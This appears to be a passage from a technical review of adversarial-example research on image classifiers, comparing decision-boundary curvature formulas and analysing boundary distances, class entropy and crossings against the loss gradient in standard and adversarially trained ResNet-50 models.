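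| Sphere | Version from Moosavi-Dezfooli's 2019 thesis | Version from Poole and colleagues (2016) | Paiton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions, R = 1 | 24 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 5 dimensions, R = 1 | 72 | 0.2 | about 10⁻¹⁶ |
| 10 dimensions, R = 1 | 150 | 0.1 | about 10⁻¹⁶ |

The entries are average absolute errors. The 2016 version comes from *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, which studied networks with random weights. Its errors all equal 1/(nR), where n is the number of dimensions. This is exactly the error from averaging in one extra zero, because the matrix has n eigenvalues but the boundary has only n − 1 principal curvatures, and the extra eigenvalue, which corresponds to the normal, is zero. Fawzi and colleagues count only the nonzero eigenvalues, which removes the extra one here. For CIFAR-10, including it would change the mean curvature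 by only one part in 3,072.

The errors for the thesis version have a different source. The printed formula is P = I − ∇F∇Fᵀ, which is a projection only if the gradient has length 1. For the two-dimensional sphere, the formula gives an error of 4 with the unscaled gradient and 0.5 with the gradient scaled to length 1. The reported 24 appears only if the calculation subtracts the gradient's squared length, a single number, from every entry of the identity matrix I. The other entries in that column match this calculation. The largest errors seem to come from how the test implemented the formula, so they are poor evidence that the earlier curvature measurements were wrong.

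For steps along the boundary, Paiton and colleagues derive the Hessian divided by the gradient's length, which agrees with the usual method. A later step in the printed derivation confuses two indices, so the matrix of second derivatives, which should be symmetric, isn't. Testing the formula on a sphere wouldn't reveal this mistake, because a sphere's mixed second derivatives are all zero. The mistake also has no effect if the last coordinate axis points along the normal, and Paiton and colleagues do suggest rotating the axes for numerical stability. They acknowledge that the earlier studies may have computed the correct curvature for their own cases. The agreement on negative mean curvature near ordinary images suggests that at least this finding doesn't depend on the choice of formula.

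### Which explanations fit the distances

Paiton and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples occupy dense regions, as Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014. They reject Szegedy and colleagues' 2013 proposal that the errors are isolated. If errors were scattered like the rational numbers, the boundary would be arbitrarily close in every direction, and the distance to it would not grow smoothly with dimension.

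Fawzi and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They assembled 1,000 pairs of images, each with an ordinary ImageNet photograph and a perturbed photograph of something else that CaffeNet put in the same class. For every pair, they found a path between the two images along which all the points they sampled kept that label. At least for these images, the misclassified photographs were in the same connected region as correctly classified ones.

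Paiton and colleagues also reject a 2019 proposal by Yu and colleagues that sharp protrusions of the boundary cause adversarial examples. A narrow protrusion would be close to the input in only a few directions, whereas the measured boundary was close throughout 50-dimensional subspaces. But 50 is less than 2% of the 3,072 input dimensions, and the search chose the dimensions in which the boundary was closest. A protrusion that was broad in those dimensions and thin in the rest would give the same result.

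Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples fill broad regions because networks are nearly linear. The evidence supports the claim that the regions are broad, but linear scores can't account for 50 short orthogonal perturbations per image. The measurements also stop at the first boundary crossing, so they don't determine how far the errors extend beyond it.

### Crossings that run against the gradient

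The random directions can also help test whether a successful perturbation needs a positive inner product with the loss gradient, although Paiton and colleagues do not use them this way. They drew directions evenly from each subspace with Muller's 1959 method, which combines the basis vectors using random weights from a bell curve centered on zero. A direction d is therefore as likely as its opposite −d, so on average at most half of the directions have a positive inner product with any fixed gradient.

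For each subspace size, the researchers report the share of directions in which the boundary lay outside the pixel range, averaged over the 100 images. In the adversarially trained ResNet-50, the boundary was within the range for at least 60% of directions. Only 50% of random directions would have a positive inner product with the gradient, so even if all of those reached the boundary, at least 10% of all directions, and at least one crossing in six, must have reached it with a zero or negative inner product. A random direction is very unlikely to have an inner product of exactly zero unless the gradient is orthogonal to the whole subspace. Each average covers about 10,000 directions, so sampling error would typically change the 50% by only about half a percentage point.

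For the ordinary ResNet-50, the boundary was within the pixel range for at least 40% of directions. All of these could have had a positive inner product, so the same argument is inconclusive here. A low share doesn't mean the boundary is far away, because an image with a pixel at 0 or 1 can leave the range after a very short step. The image with an average distance of 0.0933 suggests that short crossings against the gradient occur in this network. If that average includes all the sampled directions, about half of them reached the boundary without a positive inner product after a step of about 0.09, although some of those crossings may lie slightly outside the pixel range.

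Most of these crossings can't point strongly against the gradient. In a 50-dimensional subspace, a random direction typically has a cosine with the gradient of at most about 0.14 in absolute value, even if the subspace contains the whole gradient. The 60% figure also includes crossings of any length within the pixel range, so they could be much longer than the shortest perturbation.

The 60% figure also does not show that the scores are curved, because competition between classes can produce crossings against the gradient, as it does in the linear models with more than two classes. The adversarial directions in the study led to several wrong classes. The researchers measured this variety by entropy, which is zero if every direction leads to the same wrong class. For the ordinary ResNet-50, entropy ranged from 1.01 for cars to 1.79 for trucks. Adversarial training raised it for eight of the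 ten classes in the ResNet-50 and for six in the WideResNet, so competition between classes may matter more in the adversarially trained network, the one for which the inference holds.
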